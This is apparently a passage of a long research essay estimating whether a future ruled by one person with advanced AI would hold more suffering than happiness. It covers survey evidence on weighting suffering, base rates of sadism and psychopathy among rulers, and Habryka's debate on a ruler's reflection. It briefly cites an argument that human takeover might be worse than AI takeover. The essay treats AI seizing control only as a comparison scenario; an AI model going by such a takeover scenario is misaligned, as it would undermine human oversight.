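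Ten years is about 3,650 days, so this person thinks a day of torture is no worse than 3,650 happy days are good. But a day of torture is also far more intense than an ordinary happy day, so the limit this puts on the weight on suffering is much lower than 3,650. If torture is 365 times as intense, the weight is at most 10, and if it is 3,650 times as intense, the weight is at most 1. From this answer we can infer only the product of weight and intensity, and we would need some other way to separate them.

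Health economists ask a related question when they value illnesses. They might ask a patient how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. They have had to adapt this method for conditions that people consider worse than death, which matter most when judging a future under a cruel ruler.

Answers to imagined trades also reflect things other than pleasure and pain. *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* considers how much healthy life one would give up to avoid a minute of burning alive, and describes the difficulty of ignoring the good one might do with the extra years. One remedy is to imagine a machine that produces pleasant or unpleasant feelings apart from the rest of life. The suffering may then seem just as bad, while the happiness seems much less good. Either we normally credit happiness with value that belongs to the rest of life, or we can't imagine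 how good the machine would feel.

People who have suffered extremely have experienced at least one side of the comparison between suffering and happiness. In 1973, when Dax Cowart was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. For months he asked to die, but doctors treated him against his will for ten months. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, yet he wished that he had been killed. Vinding describes him as believing that no happiness could compensate for what he went through, and bases the case for a lexical view on refusing to call such a judgement mistaken.

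Cowart's verdict is hard to dismiss as a failure of imagination, or as something he said only because he was in pain. But other survivors may judge differently, and his verdict may partly reflect anger at forced treatment. Tomasik finds he can't recall how awful his own worst suffering felt, so survivors who say it was worth it may have forgotten what they are judging. No one can feel the agony and the happiness at the same time to compare them.

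### What survey respondents require

In their first study, Caviola and colleagues recruited 474 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked them to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with a constant feeling like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with a constant feeling like torture. Participants then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. The average answer was about 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Some participants instead considered a world in which everyone alternated between the two states, and they said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

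The second study, with 356 people, varied the strength of the feelings. The researchers described a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), with 0 as neutral. "Mild" feelings were about 1 point from neutral and "extreme" feelings about 100.

In the third study, 278 people were told that the happiness and the suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that everyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral overall. Participants who accepted this still wanted about 62% of the population to be happy.

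| Happiness compared with suffering | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love, torture | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Extreme, extreme | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild, extreme | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| Mild, mild | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Extreme, mild | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild, mild, with intensities stated to be equal | 61.8% | 1.6 |

The last column is not a list of weights on suffering. The 3.1 certainly can't be one, since many people would say that torture is more intense than falling in love, and the figure could reflect that difference. The 1.6 from the third study comes closest, because the researchers had fixed the intensities. The most common answer in that study was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. So a large minority gave suffering and happiness equal weight, and the other participants raised the average.

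The mixed comparisons in the second study give a stronger reason for caution. If extreme happiness is 100 times as intense as mild suffering, someone with a weight of 1 should be satisfied once about 1% of the population is happy. Participants asked for 62%, which implies a weight of about 160. When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, someone with a weight of 1 should have asked for just over 99%. Participants asked for 82%, which implies a weight of about 0.05. No one holds both weights, so participants evidently weren't multiplying numbers of people by intensities. Many may have felt that a decent world has a happy majority.

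In another experiment that supports this suspicion, Caviola and colleagues asked 245 people to compare a world of 1,000 people in the worst possible misery with one that added 1,000 people who were slightly less miserable. On average, participants preferred the second world, apparently because its average misery was lower. That preference can't come from any weight on suffering, because the second world contains more suffering and no more happiness.

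The answers also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral people, participants thought an extremely happy person improved the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one worsened it. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, a public review of the research, has only weak confidence in this symmetry and expects it to vary with the populations presented. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum post about the studies, wondered whether participants were also thinking of the new person's parents and neighbours.

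At the other extreme, people in the team's pilot study wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. In an earlier pilot, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would give one stranger a minute of intense pain so that another could have ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the smallest amount of pleasure anyone named as enough was 800 minutes. These questions are about what a person would be willing to do, so a reluctance to harm strangers probably inflates the numbers.

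The surveys are decent evidence that many Americans give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, and that few ignore happiness altogether. They don't show which weight is correct, and they barely narrow down the weight people hold. In the invented example, concentrated control would win if the true figure were 1.6 and lose badly if it were 100.

### Whether happiness and suffering share a scale

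All these numbers are meaningful only if happiness and suffering lie on one scale, and Knutsson doubts that they do. One reason is that the two may be too different for one to be twice the size of the other. Similarly, it hardly makes sense to say that someone has close friendships to five times the extent that she is being deceived, even though friendship may be good for her and deception bad.

Tännsjö's perceptible increments would give happiness and suffering a common unit, but Knutsson finds the proposal unconvincing. If Adam can distinguish twice as many steps of displeasure as Bob, he may just be more discriminating. A designer could build a mind that noticed minute differences, and it wouldn't follow that the mind suffered enormously. Tännsjö accepts that beings with a finer sensibility count for more, and thinks this is right if pleasure and displeasure are what matter. A brain scanner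 wouldn't solve the problem either, because somebody would first have to decide which brain states counted as equal amounts of happiness and suffering.

Knutsson describes his scepticism as the usual view among economists, but the economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees and argues from evolution that happiness can be measured in the required way. If Knutsson is right, people who disagree about whether the future will be good on balance may be disagreeing about values rather than facts.

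Knutsson mentions the fallback of imagining each outcome as a whole and asking which you prefer, without adding anything up. The break-even weight can still be used in a similar way. In the invented example, one unit of happiness was everything good in the benevolent ruler's world, and one unit of suffering was everything bad in the malevolent ruler's world. A break-even weight of 3.7 therefore means that the verdict goes against concentrated control if you think the malevolent world is more than 3.7 times as bad as the benevolent world is good.

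You could find your own ratio by considering a choice between an empty future and a gamble that gives the world either the benevolent or the malevolent ruler. Suppose you would take the gamble only if the chance of the malevolent ruler were below 21%. At 21%, the benevolent world is nearly four times as likely as the malevolent one, so you must regard the malevolent world as nearly four times as bad as the benevolent one is good. If your limit were 1%, your ratio would be 99.

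This version doesn't require an instrument that measures feelings. But the number it produces reflects one person's preferences and mixes their weight on suffering with their dislike of risk, so it can't settle an argument with someone whose preferences differ. You would also have to place the indifferent ruler's world and the world of shared power on the same personal scale. If people can only rank outcomes, and can't say how much worse one is than another, there is no break-even weight. The calculation could then support a verdict only if one arrangement were better in every respect, or if people adopted a rule such as avoiding the worst possible moment of experience.

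### Three asymmetries that people confuse

"Suffering outweighs happiness" can mean at least three things. It can be the moral claim that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, the psychological claim that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures, or the claim that a given quantity of matter or energy produces more suffering than happiness.

Tomasik accepts the moral claim and, for evolved animals, the psychological one. He reports the researcher Carl Shulman's explanation that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a single event, while the best single event gains it only a chance of one pregnancy, so evolution would have favored making some pains more intense than any pleasure. That explanation wouldn't apply to designed minds. Tomasik thinks most components of pain have a counterpart in pleasure, as wanting an experience to stop does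 in wanting it to continue, and that a designed mind could in principle feel pleasure as strong as the pain of torture. He would still give priority to preventing the torture.

Benthamite, who makes short videos on ethics, responds to Ord's worry that happiness and suffering have no natural units by proposing to define both using a fixed number of elementary particles. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain those particles could form, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the brain they could form that suffers most. This definition is clear, but if the suffering brain feels its state ten times as intensely as the happy one, the unit of suffering already includes that factor of ten. Anyone who then added extra weight because agony is so intense would be counting the intensity twice.

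In the break-even calculation, the expected loss from a malevolent ruler is the probability of such a ruler multiplied by the moral weight on suffering, the intensity of the suffering and the amount of experience the ruler's resources can produce. Doubling any one of these factors doubles the expected loss.

| Change | Moral weight | Intensity | Amount produced | Expected loss at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
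| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Suffering counts twice as much | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| The pain is twice as intense | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Suffering costs half as much to produce | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| One doubling entered in all three places | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |

The three affect the rest of the comparison differently. A higher moral weight also makes the suffering under distributed control count for more, whereas the ability to produce agony with few resources matters mainly where somebody wants to do so.

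Double counting can reverse the verdict. Suppose a survey respondent has a moral weight of 1.5 and also thinks that torture is twice as intense as the happiness it is compared with. She will say that it takes three happy people to outweigh one tortured person. The correct way to apply her views to the invented example is to double the malevolent ruler's suffering and set *w* at 1.5. Concentrated control is then worth 0.38 and distributed control 0.37, so concentrated control is narrowly better. If an analyst takes her answer of 3 as the moral weight and also doubles the suffering, concentrated control falls to 0.22 and distributed control only to 0.34.

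Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, may also count some suffering twice. He takes a worldwide poll in which people rated their lives from 0 to 10, treats scores below 5 as suffering and scores above 5 as happiness, and multiplies the low scores by factors of between 1.5 and 3 drawn from Caviola and colleagues. Suffering then makes up 59% of the total, whereas happiness predominates in the unweighted scores. He interprets the factors as measurements of how people experience suffering rather than as moral judgements. But if someone rates her life at 1 because her misery is intense, the score already reflects that intensity, and multiplying it by a factor for intensity counts the same misery twice. This could change the result, because on his figures suffering predominates once all the low scores are multiplied by about 1.5.

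## How likely a ruler is to be malevolent or indifferent

The invented example gave the ruler a 5% chance of being malevolent and a 45% chance of being indifferent. Nobody has measured either probability. An estimate can start from how common cruelty and callousness are among people in general, then adjust for the kind of people who win power and how holding it changes them.

Psychologists use "malevolence" in a broader sense than the one used here. *What is malevolence?*, a review of the research for readers concerned with the far future, defines it as a tendency to disvalue or fail to value other people's wellbeing. That definition covers both a careerist who would ruin a colleague for a promotion without caring about the harm and a bully who would ruin the colleague to see him suffer. In the terms used here, the careerist would make an indifferent ruler and the bully a malevolent one.

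Most of the research concerns four "dark" traits. Machiavellians manipulate people to get what they want, narcissists have an inflated sense of their own importance, and psychopaths lack empathy and guilt and are often reckless. These three traits make people willing to cause suffering, while the fourth, sadism, makes them enjoy it.

### How common the traits are

The figures below all come from *What is malevolence?*, which gathers them from several studies.

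| Trait or attitude | Sample | Instrument and cut-off | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 11,497 adults in 16 Western samples | Several instruments, each with its own cut-off | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy | General adult population | Psychopathy Checklist-Revised | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy | Managers, executives and some other professionals | Several instruments | 12.9% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 43,093 US adults | At least five of nine symptoms, at least one of them disruptive | 6.2% |
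| Wish to make some people suffer | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | Agreement with one statement | 16.7% |
| Taking revenge for a serious wrong | German household panel, 2021 | At least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 | About 12% |
| High overall "dark" score | Over 2 million visitors to a website | Average answer of at least 4 out of 5 | About 3% |

Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier studies to get the psychopathy estimates, and the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6% to 7.9% for the overall figure and 0% to 3.7% for the checklist. Critics of the checklist say it gives too much weight to confirmed crimes, so it may miss a callous executive with a clean record.

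That matters because the people most likely to win lasting power are probably not in prison. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that the checklist combines two groups of features. The first includes cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second includes impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. They think a cruel person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than one without it, although the one without it would have a higher total score.

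Changing the diagnostic cut-off can change the estimated rate of a disorder severalfold. The 6.2% figure for narcissistic personality disorder includes anyone with five symptoms if at least one of them caused trouble at work or in social life. When other researchers reanalyzed the same survey and counted only symptoms that caused distress or impairment, the rate fell to 1%. The stricter rule leaves out contented narcissists, who are arguably more worrying as rulers than unhappy ones.

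For everyday sadism, the review relies on a single survey statement rather than a score with a cut-off. About 6% of respondents strongly agreed, and another 10% agreed, that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. In the same survey, about 12% denied that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, which suggests indifference more than sadism.

According to the review, perhaps 4% of respondents answered these questions carelessly or as a joke, but people probably still understate their dark traits overall, because admitting to them is embarrassing and a clever manipulator can easily fake the answers.

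### Why a high score is not a wish for mass suffering

A respondent who agrees that she would like to make "some people" suffer may be thinking only of a violent stepfather. With unlimited power, she might punish him and then do a great deal of good. She would count as malevolent on the definition used here, since she wants someone to suffer, but we cannot tell from her answer how many people she would hurt.

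A high psychopathy score mostly indicates a lack of empathy and guilt, so it is better evidence of indifference than of malice. An article in The Psychologist, a magazine for British psychologists, also warns against treating psychopaths as a distinct group. All these traits lie on a continuum, and *Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the subject, suggests that moderate levels may matter too.

People can also dislike their own dark traits. *What is malevolence?* describes a study in which even people with relatively high levels of these traits rated them below the midpoint for likeability. A man who is ashamed of enjoying his rivals' humiliation might use new powers of self-control to stop. Others approve of their cruelty, regard compassion as weakness, and would not want to change.

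Personality questionnaires can miss malevolence as well as exaggerate it. Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not the suffering deters anyone. A person can reach that view through religion or philosophy without being callous or sadistic. As a ruler, he might be gentle with his friends and still imprison wrongdoers forever.

In the comments on his essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka says that he has been disappointed each time he has looked for good evidence that some people intrinsically like hurting others, and that he suspects researchers want to find categorically evil people. A commenter replied by citing prosecutions of offenders who blackmail children into harming themselves and tell one another how much they enjoy it. Such cases prove that extreme sadists exist, but they don't show how many there are.

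### Whether the route to power favours cruel people

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often rise to power. Their first examples are the dictators who killed the most. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, repeatedly watched the film of their deaths.

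They suggest several reasons why this might be a pattern. Narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power and fame, so they try harder to get them. Their traits may also help them succeed. When law and order break down, someone who hesitates to murder or betray is at a disadvantage against someone who doesn't.

People often fail to notice such traits or to keep those who have them out of power. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

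The dictators are weak evidence about rulers in general, because they are famous for the harm they did. To learn how often autocrats are malevolent, a historian would have to assess all of them, including the forgotten ones. Althaus and Baumann name several autocrats whose policies were relatively beneficial, among them Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. They also admit that historians may look harder for malice in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good.

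The psychopathy figures give limited evidence of selection. The rate is 12.9% among managers and similar professionals and 4.5% overall, so the odds of psychopathy are about three times as high among these professionals. But a manager's position is very different from a world ruler's. The contest for total control might favour callousness much more strongly, or it might weed out people too reckless to plan for years.

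In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that we should judge a human takeover by the average person who would use AI to seize the world, who is probably worse than the average person. Humans vary enormously in kindness, and he expects those willing to take over to have more dark traits. Partly for this reason, he leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, though he labels the piece a rough research note.

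Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect cooperation, law and other people's freedom than on what they want in the long run. This corrects his initial picture, in which only people below a certain point on a bell curve of moral character are willing to seize power. A coup is therefore strong evidence that its leader will break rules, but weaker evidence that he is cruel. For example, a zealot who overthrows a government to end poverty shows contempt for people's consent without showing any desire to make them suffer.

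Even so, selection for one dark trait tends to bring others with it. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are substantially correlated. Sadism tends to accompany them too. Suppose, for illustration, that Machiavellianism and sadism both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, and that rulers are more Machiavellian than about 98% of people. Then about 6% of rulers would be among the most sadistic 1% of people, even though sadism didn't help them gain power. With a correlation of 0.3, the share would be about 3.5%.

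### Competence, ruthlessness and technical skill

Habryka replies that selection for high office must be mostly for competence. He guesses that Putin is only at about the 90th percentile of evil, if such a scale makes sense, and thinks people are far too ready to believe the worst of foreign leaders.

Habryka is probably right about competence, but this doesn't limit the chance of malevolence much. Singling out one person from 8 billion takes about 33 halvings of the population. Narrowing the field to the cruellest 1% takes fewer than seven, which leaves about 26 for competence and luck. So most of the selection could be for competence even if every ruler came from the cruellest 1%. The argument is reassuring only if cruelty of the relevant kind is also very rare to begin with, which Habryka believes it is.

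He has a stronger reply to the evidence from dictators' behaviour. Drawing on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers stay in power, he argues that a ruler who depends on a few backers has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever the ruler's own preferences. If a sadist and a reluctant pragmatist would both have jailed the same opponent, the jailing hardly helps us tell them apart. Acts that serve no purpose, such as watching a film of an execution again and again, are more revealing.

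One commenter doubts that competence and cruelty are so separate, because getting to the top of a violent hierarchy partly takes skill at stopping rivals from organising, and Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup. Another says that many people in their circle who were selected for "leadership potential" relish crushing others' wills. But a taste for cruelty can also be a handicap, since a politician who humiliates allies for fun makes enemies that a colder rival would not.

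A future ruler might also come to power through control of advanced AI. Winning could then depend less on intimidation and betrayal and more on technical foresight, so past coups would be less informative about the winner's character. Davidson's argument would still apply to anyone who chose to take power from everybody else, but it would be much weaker for someone who gained control without seeking it.

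### From a base rate to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two steps. Let *p* be the share of people who are malevolent, and let *k* be how many times likelier a malevolent person is to become the ruler than anyone else. The probability that the ruler is malevolent is

*p* × *k* / (*p* × *k* + 1 − *p*).

If 1% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to win power, the chance of a malevolent ruler is (0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99), or about 9%. This is like a lottery among 10,000 people in which the 100 malevolent people hold ten tickets each and everyone else holds one, so the malevolent hold 1,000 of the 10,900 tickets.

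Modest advantages can multiply to give a ratio of ten. People who were five times as likely as others to seek supreme power, and twice as likely to succeed if they tried, would have that ratio.

| Share of people who are malevolent | Twice as likely to win | Ten times | Fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |

If malevolence were three times as common among rulers as in the general population, the ratio that the figures for managers suggest, a base rate of 1% would mean that only about 3% of rulers were malevolent. But *What is malevolence?* raises the possibility that some environments, such as the leadership of North Korea, select so strongly for malevolence that its prevalence in the population barely matters.

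The same calculation suggests that an indifferent ruler is more likely than a malevolent one. If 4.5% of people are callous enough to count as psychopaths and they are ten times as likely as others to win power, the chance that a ruler is one of them is about 32%. Competition for power may also favor callousness more directly than cruelty. One commenter in the debate about Putin thinks powerful people "end up selected for callousness first and foremost", because hurting people is often part of the job and troubles callous people less.

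Psychopathy is also a narrow measure of indifference, because most people who care deeply about some others care little about the rest. Habryka thinks it quite likely that some people don't care at all about certain others, but doubts that anyone cares about no one. A ruler might be benevolent towards his own country and indifferent to foreigners, or care about all humans but not about animals. The probability of an indifferent ruler therefore depends on whose suffering is being considered, and it could easily exceed one half for animals or unfamiliar kinds of mind.

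### What holding power does to people

The calculation so far treats character as fixed. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and that most people who reach the top of an autocracy might become more malevolent. But the effect is conditional in the studies they cite. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) found that corruption among leaders depends on both power and testosterone, and Cislak and colleagues (2018) concluded that power corrupts but control does not. Even a leader who becomes corrupt may only be greedy, without wanting people to suffer.

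The history of autocrats supports a limited version of the claim. A commenter on Habryka's essay observes that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became much more brutal once nobody could check them. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev later led the same state as Stalin, with broadly the same ideology, and did far less harm. This suggests that the office alone doesn't make people as brutal as Stalin. The comparison is imperfect because neither man was as secure as Stalin, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964.

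We also can't tell whether unchecked power changed Stalin or only allowed him to do what he had always wanted. If he was malevolent before he gained power, the base rate of malevolence already includes people like him, and including them in an allowance for people corrupted by power would count them twice. That allowance should cover only people who would have stayed decent without power.

But a ruler certain of staying in power has little practical need for repression, and Davidson thinks this might lead even someone with dark traits to behave better. Habryka likewise guesses that Putin doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals.

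But the need to hold on to power also restrains people. A leader who relies on generals and officials can't spend his days tormenting enemies, and he must stay sane enough to govern. Complete security would remove that restraint. After decades of practice, someone who learned ruthlessness to survive may also come to value it for its own sake. Security would therefore help if the ruler used cruelty only as a tool, but make things worse if he enjoys it.

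Suppose that power turns a fraction *c* of the other rulers malevolent and that security leads a fraction *r* of the malevolent ones to give up their cruelty. A probability of malevolence *q* at the start of the reign becomes

*q* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × *c*.

If power corrupts 5% of the rulers who are not malevolent and reforms nobody, the probability rises from 9% to about 14%. If it corrupts nobody and reforms half of the malevolent rulers, the probability falls to about 5%. If it corrupts 5% and reforms half, the probability stays at about 9%. There is no good evidence for any particular value of *c* or *r*, since no one has ever held power this secure.

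### What people have guessed

A few participants in the online debate have given numerical estimates of how likely a ruler is to be malevolent. All the figures below are guesses, and each uses a different definition of malevolence.

| What counts as malevolent | Who made the guess | People in general | A ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having more sadism than empathy once free of pressure | A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum | About 1% | About 10% |
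| Valuing others' suffering for its own sake, even when all-powerful and safe | A writer disagreeing with Habryka | 5% to 50% | Higher, with no figure |
| Wanting suffering on a large scale after reflection | A commenter replying to that writer | Under 5% | No figure |
| Actively preferring torture, as opposed to hating particular people | Habryka | "Extremely rare" | About 3%, for Putin |

The commenter who guessed 1% compared sadism with empathy because someone can have both, so a person who sometimes enjoys a rival's pain but usually feels for others would not count. He raised the figure to about 10% for rulers because psychopaths seek and gain power, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 11. He was fairly optimistic about everyone else. He looked informally at hereditary rulers who had lived without much pressure and thought about half had governed quite well, while the rest had favoured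 the nobles around them and ignored the commoners. The rulers who ignored commoners sound indifferent rather than malevolent.

The range of 5% to 50% is much higher partly because its author includes people who want unbelievers to be tortured forever and think this is just. If malevolent people were ten times as likely as others to win power, these base rates would put the chance of a malevolent ruler between about a third and nine tenths. The commenter who replied doubted that even a desire for revenge against particular enemies was that common, though he found it conceivable, and he thought a lasting wish for suffering on a large scale was much rarer.

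Habryka's 3% estimate is for one man and a narrow trait. It excludes a ruler who wants revenge on a few thousand enemies, who would count as malevolent under the definition used here. His figure and the 10% guess could therefore both be right. If people with the narrow trait are ten times as likely to win power, a 3% chance for a ruler would correspond to about 0.3% of people in general, or roughly one in three hundred, wanting others tortured even without a grudge against them.

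## How much happiness and suffering each kind of ruler would produce

The break-even weight depends on how likely each kind of ruler is and how much happiness and suffering each would cause. The invented example assumed that a malevolent ruler would cause as much suffering as a benevolent one would create happiness, and that an indifferent ruler would cause a fiftieth as much suffering. Those are bold assumptions, because a malevolent ruler who tortures a few thousand enemies and leaves everyone else alone does far less harm than one who fills planets with victims.

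### Why a cruel ruler might do limited harm

Habryka claims in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* that even bad actors would want a flourishing world. He imagines a ruler who has ample resources, fears no rivals, and controls an AI that helps him grow wiser and then carries out what he wants on reflection. Habryka thinks this ruler would no longer have much use for the terror that keeps dictators in power.

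Such a ruler might still hate people, but Habryka thinks hatred usually has a particular target. A ruler who hates Bob can keep Bob on Earth and torture him forever, and can do the same to thousands of other enemies. But the ruler has a limited number of enemies, and his resources might support people around a vast number of stars. To make the whole future bad, he would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks very few people would want this, and that the fanatics who might want it are too unbalanced to win and keep power.

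A ruler might also create people for his own gratification, as admirers or as enemies to defeat. Habryka thinks this is a more likely way to waste the future, but he doubts that they would suffer much. Someone designed only to admire might lack most of the mental processes that suffering requires.

Habryka expects the good in the ruler's world to come from ordinary wishes. Putin has friends and people he loves. Nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, and Habryka thinks this wish alone would eventually fill the cosmos.

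Habryka argues that a ruler would fill the universe with real suffering only if he cared about the full depth of his victims' experience, because otherwise hollow imitations would satisfy him. One commenter pointed out that the same reasoning applies to happiness. A ruler would fill the universe with real happiness only if he cared about the full depth of other people's happiness, and one who merely liked company might settle for hollow friends. This objection is weaker for a ruler who wants children, since most parents care how their children really feel. For a ruler without that kind of love, the argument implies a future with little suffering and little happiness.

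### Whether cruelty grows with resources

Kaj Sotala, in the comments on Habryka's essay, describes a hatred with no natural limit. The ruler subjects Bob to the worst torture possible and is then furious that Bob isn't suffering even more. Since he can't make one Bob suffer more, he makes another. Each copy brings only a moment's relief, so he keeps making them with whatever resources he has.

Habryka sees this as a dysfunctional loop that a person would drop on reflection. Sotala agrees that some people would. But a ruler who saw his hatred as part of himself might realise that calming down would mean less pain for Bob, and arrange his reflection to preserve the hatred.

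A ruler who enjoys cruelty for its own sake could cause suffering even without having enemies. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, points out that some people enjoy terrorising others, and that many like having a group they may mistreat. Their ideal world might include such a group, kept in order to suffer. Ruthenis also mentions zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expects that wish to fade once the zealot knows all the facts, but Ruthenis thinks an idea of justice that includes punishment could outlast the belief in God that produced it.

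Another comment compares sadists with lovers of art, who want future generations to invent new kinds of art as well as preserve the old. Someone who loved cruelty might feel the same about new kinds of torment. The commenter sees no reason why a settled taste for torture should grow more slowly with resources than any other taste. Habryka accepts that his argument is much weaker for people like this and relies on them being very rare.

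Perhaps a sadist wants only the feeling of power. One commenter proposes asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film that bores them, but parents look after a sick child through a miserable night. If a sadist would give up domination once it stopped feeling good, then with advanced technology a drug or a machine might supply the feeling without victims. Habryka distrusts this reasoning, even though it would help his case, because it could reduce every human wish to a wish for pleasant feelings.

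Ruthenis also describes a ruler who has no interest in a large civilisation. He stores most of his resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small circle of people who live and die at his whim. There would then be about as much terror as flourishing, and possibly more.

The table puts four malevolent rulers into the invented example in turn and leaves every other number as it was.

| What the malevolent ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Result |
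|---|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on torture | 0 | 1 | Break-even weight of about 3.7 |
| Spends half on tormenting a despised group and lets everyone else flourish | 0.5 | 0.5 | Break-even weight of about 12 |
| Tortures a fixed list of enemies and lets everyone else flourish | 0.9 | Almost 0 | Concentrated control is better at every weight |
| Keeps a small court and leaves the rest of the universe unused | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Concentrated control is better at every weight |

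Life in the small court may be worse than not existing for the people in it. But the court is so small compared with the cosmos that this outcome is nearly the same as an empty universe, so the main loss is the happiness that other people could have had.

With these numbers, the weight on suffering can change the verdict only if the malevolent ruler causes more than 0.22 units of suffering, about a fifth of the maximum. Below that, the 5% chance of his cruelty adds less expected suffering than the 0.02 units produced by shared power. The threshold depends on invented figures, but whatever the figures, a cruel ruler adds little to total suffering if his hatred stays fixed on particular people, and can account for most of it if his hatred expands with his resources.

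### Whether the ruler would reflect

Habryka's argument is about what a ruler would want after long reflection. Zach Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that Putin would very likely not reflect on anything important, even with a superintelligent AI at his command. People dislike changing their minds, and they may ignore an adviser who tells them they are wrong or bad.

Habryka answers that the ruler would have a very long time. Putin understands the value of intelligence and probably doesn't want to die, so he could improve himself gradually over centuries, and he would have to work hard to stay the same. But another commenter points out that he could become far more intelligent and better informed without ever examining his values. Judged by his present values, protecting them from change is even rational. His new intelligence would then only make him better at getting what he already wanted.

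Habryka concedes that most of the ways Putin might come to rule would lead to much more foolish decisions, and doesn't defend those cases. This limits how well his conclusion can support an estimate of expected suffering, which has to include rulers who act on their first impulses.

The May 2026 rebuttal to Habryka argues that the outcome of reflection may depend on the order of its steps. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge before he gained complete control over his own mind, he would learn that the Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, and his hatred would lose its basis. If he gained control first, he might worry about drifting away from his ideals, and so fix them in place before he learned anything that could undermine them.

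One reader objected that nobody gains by turning a means into an end, so a Hitler who hated Jews only for what he thought they had done would have no reason to make the hatred permanent. That is true of someone who sees his hatred as a means, but few people who hate see it that way. Another reader thought that a ruler with a trustworthy AI would ask it for advice before altering his own mind and that the AI would warn him, but the warning would help only if he listened.

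The rebuttal's author also expects people to continue in their current direction. Kind people might use the new tools to become kinder, while callous people would see no reason to acquire compassion. Some rulers might ruin the future without malice. Someone who believed that death gives life meaning could make everyone mortal forever, and someone who believed that life is suffering could end all life. In the break-even formula, a ruler who ends all life adds no happiness and no further suffering, so he counts against concentrated control only through what is lost.

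### How many good lives offset one victim

Habryka and some of his critics would disagree even if they predicted the same future. In the comments, Lukas Gloor objects that eternal torture is more than a small flaw in an otherwise wonderful future. On his values, it is far worse than having no future at all. Habryka replies that one person's torture must cancel out some large number *N* of flourishing lives, and that the question is how big *N* is.

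*N* is the weight on suffering multiplied by how many times more intense the torture is than the flourishing. Suppose a ruler tortures 10,000 enemies while 100 billion other people flourish. There are 10 million flourishing people for each victim, so this world is better than an empty one if *N* is below 10 million. If torture is 1,000 times as intense as flourishing, the weight on suffering would have to be below 10,000. If equally large populations flourished around a billion stars and the number of victims stayed the same, both limits would be about a billion times higher.

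No *N* is large enough for Gloor when the future would consist of new people. He would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible. He is less certain when the paradise is for people who already exist, because he thinks their goals matter in a way the goals of merely possible people do not. In that case he would accept some rate of exchange between happiness and suffering. He would also accept a civilisation's choice to take the risk, especially if individuals could opt out.

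Gloor's weight on suffering depends on who enjoys the happiness, whereas the break-even formula uses one weight for everyone. Nearly all the people who might be happy over a very long future don't exist yet, so his stricter judgement would apply to almost the whole total.

Habryka tried to persuade another commenter with similar values by describing a single life that is wonderful except for a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, or about one part in three trillion. Most people would accept such a life. The commenter replied that the example supports Habryka only if long torture differs from a tenth of a second of it only in length, and if good and bad add up both across time and across people.

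The break-even formula relies on the same assumptions about adding across time and across people. It doesn't need the assumption about length, because an analyst can count each second of prolonged torture as more intense than a second of a brief shock. Anyone who rejects adding across people won't accept the formula's totals, even if the estimates are careful.

### Suffering as a by-product

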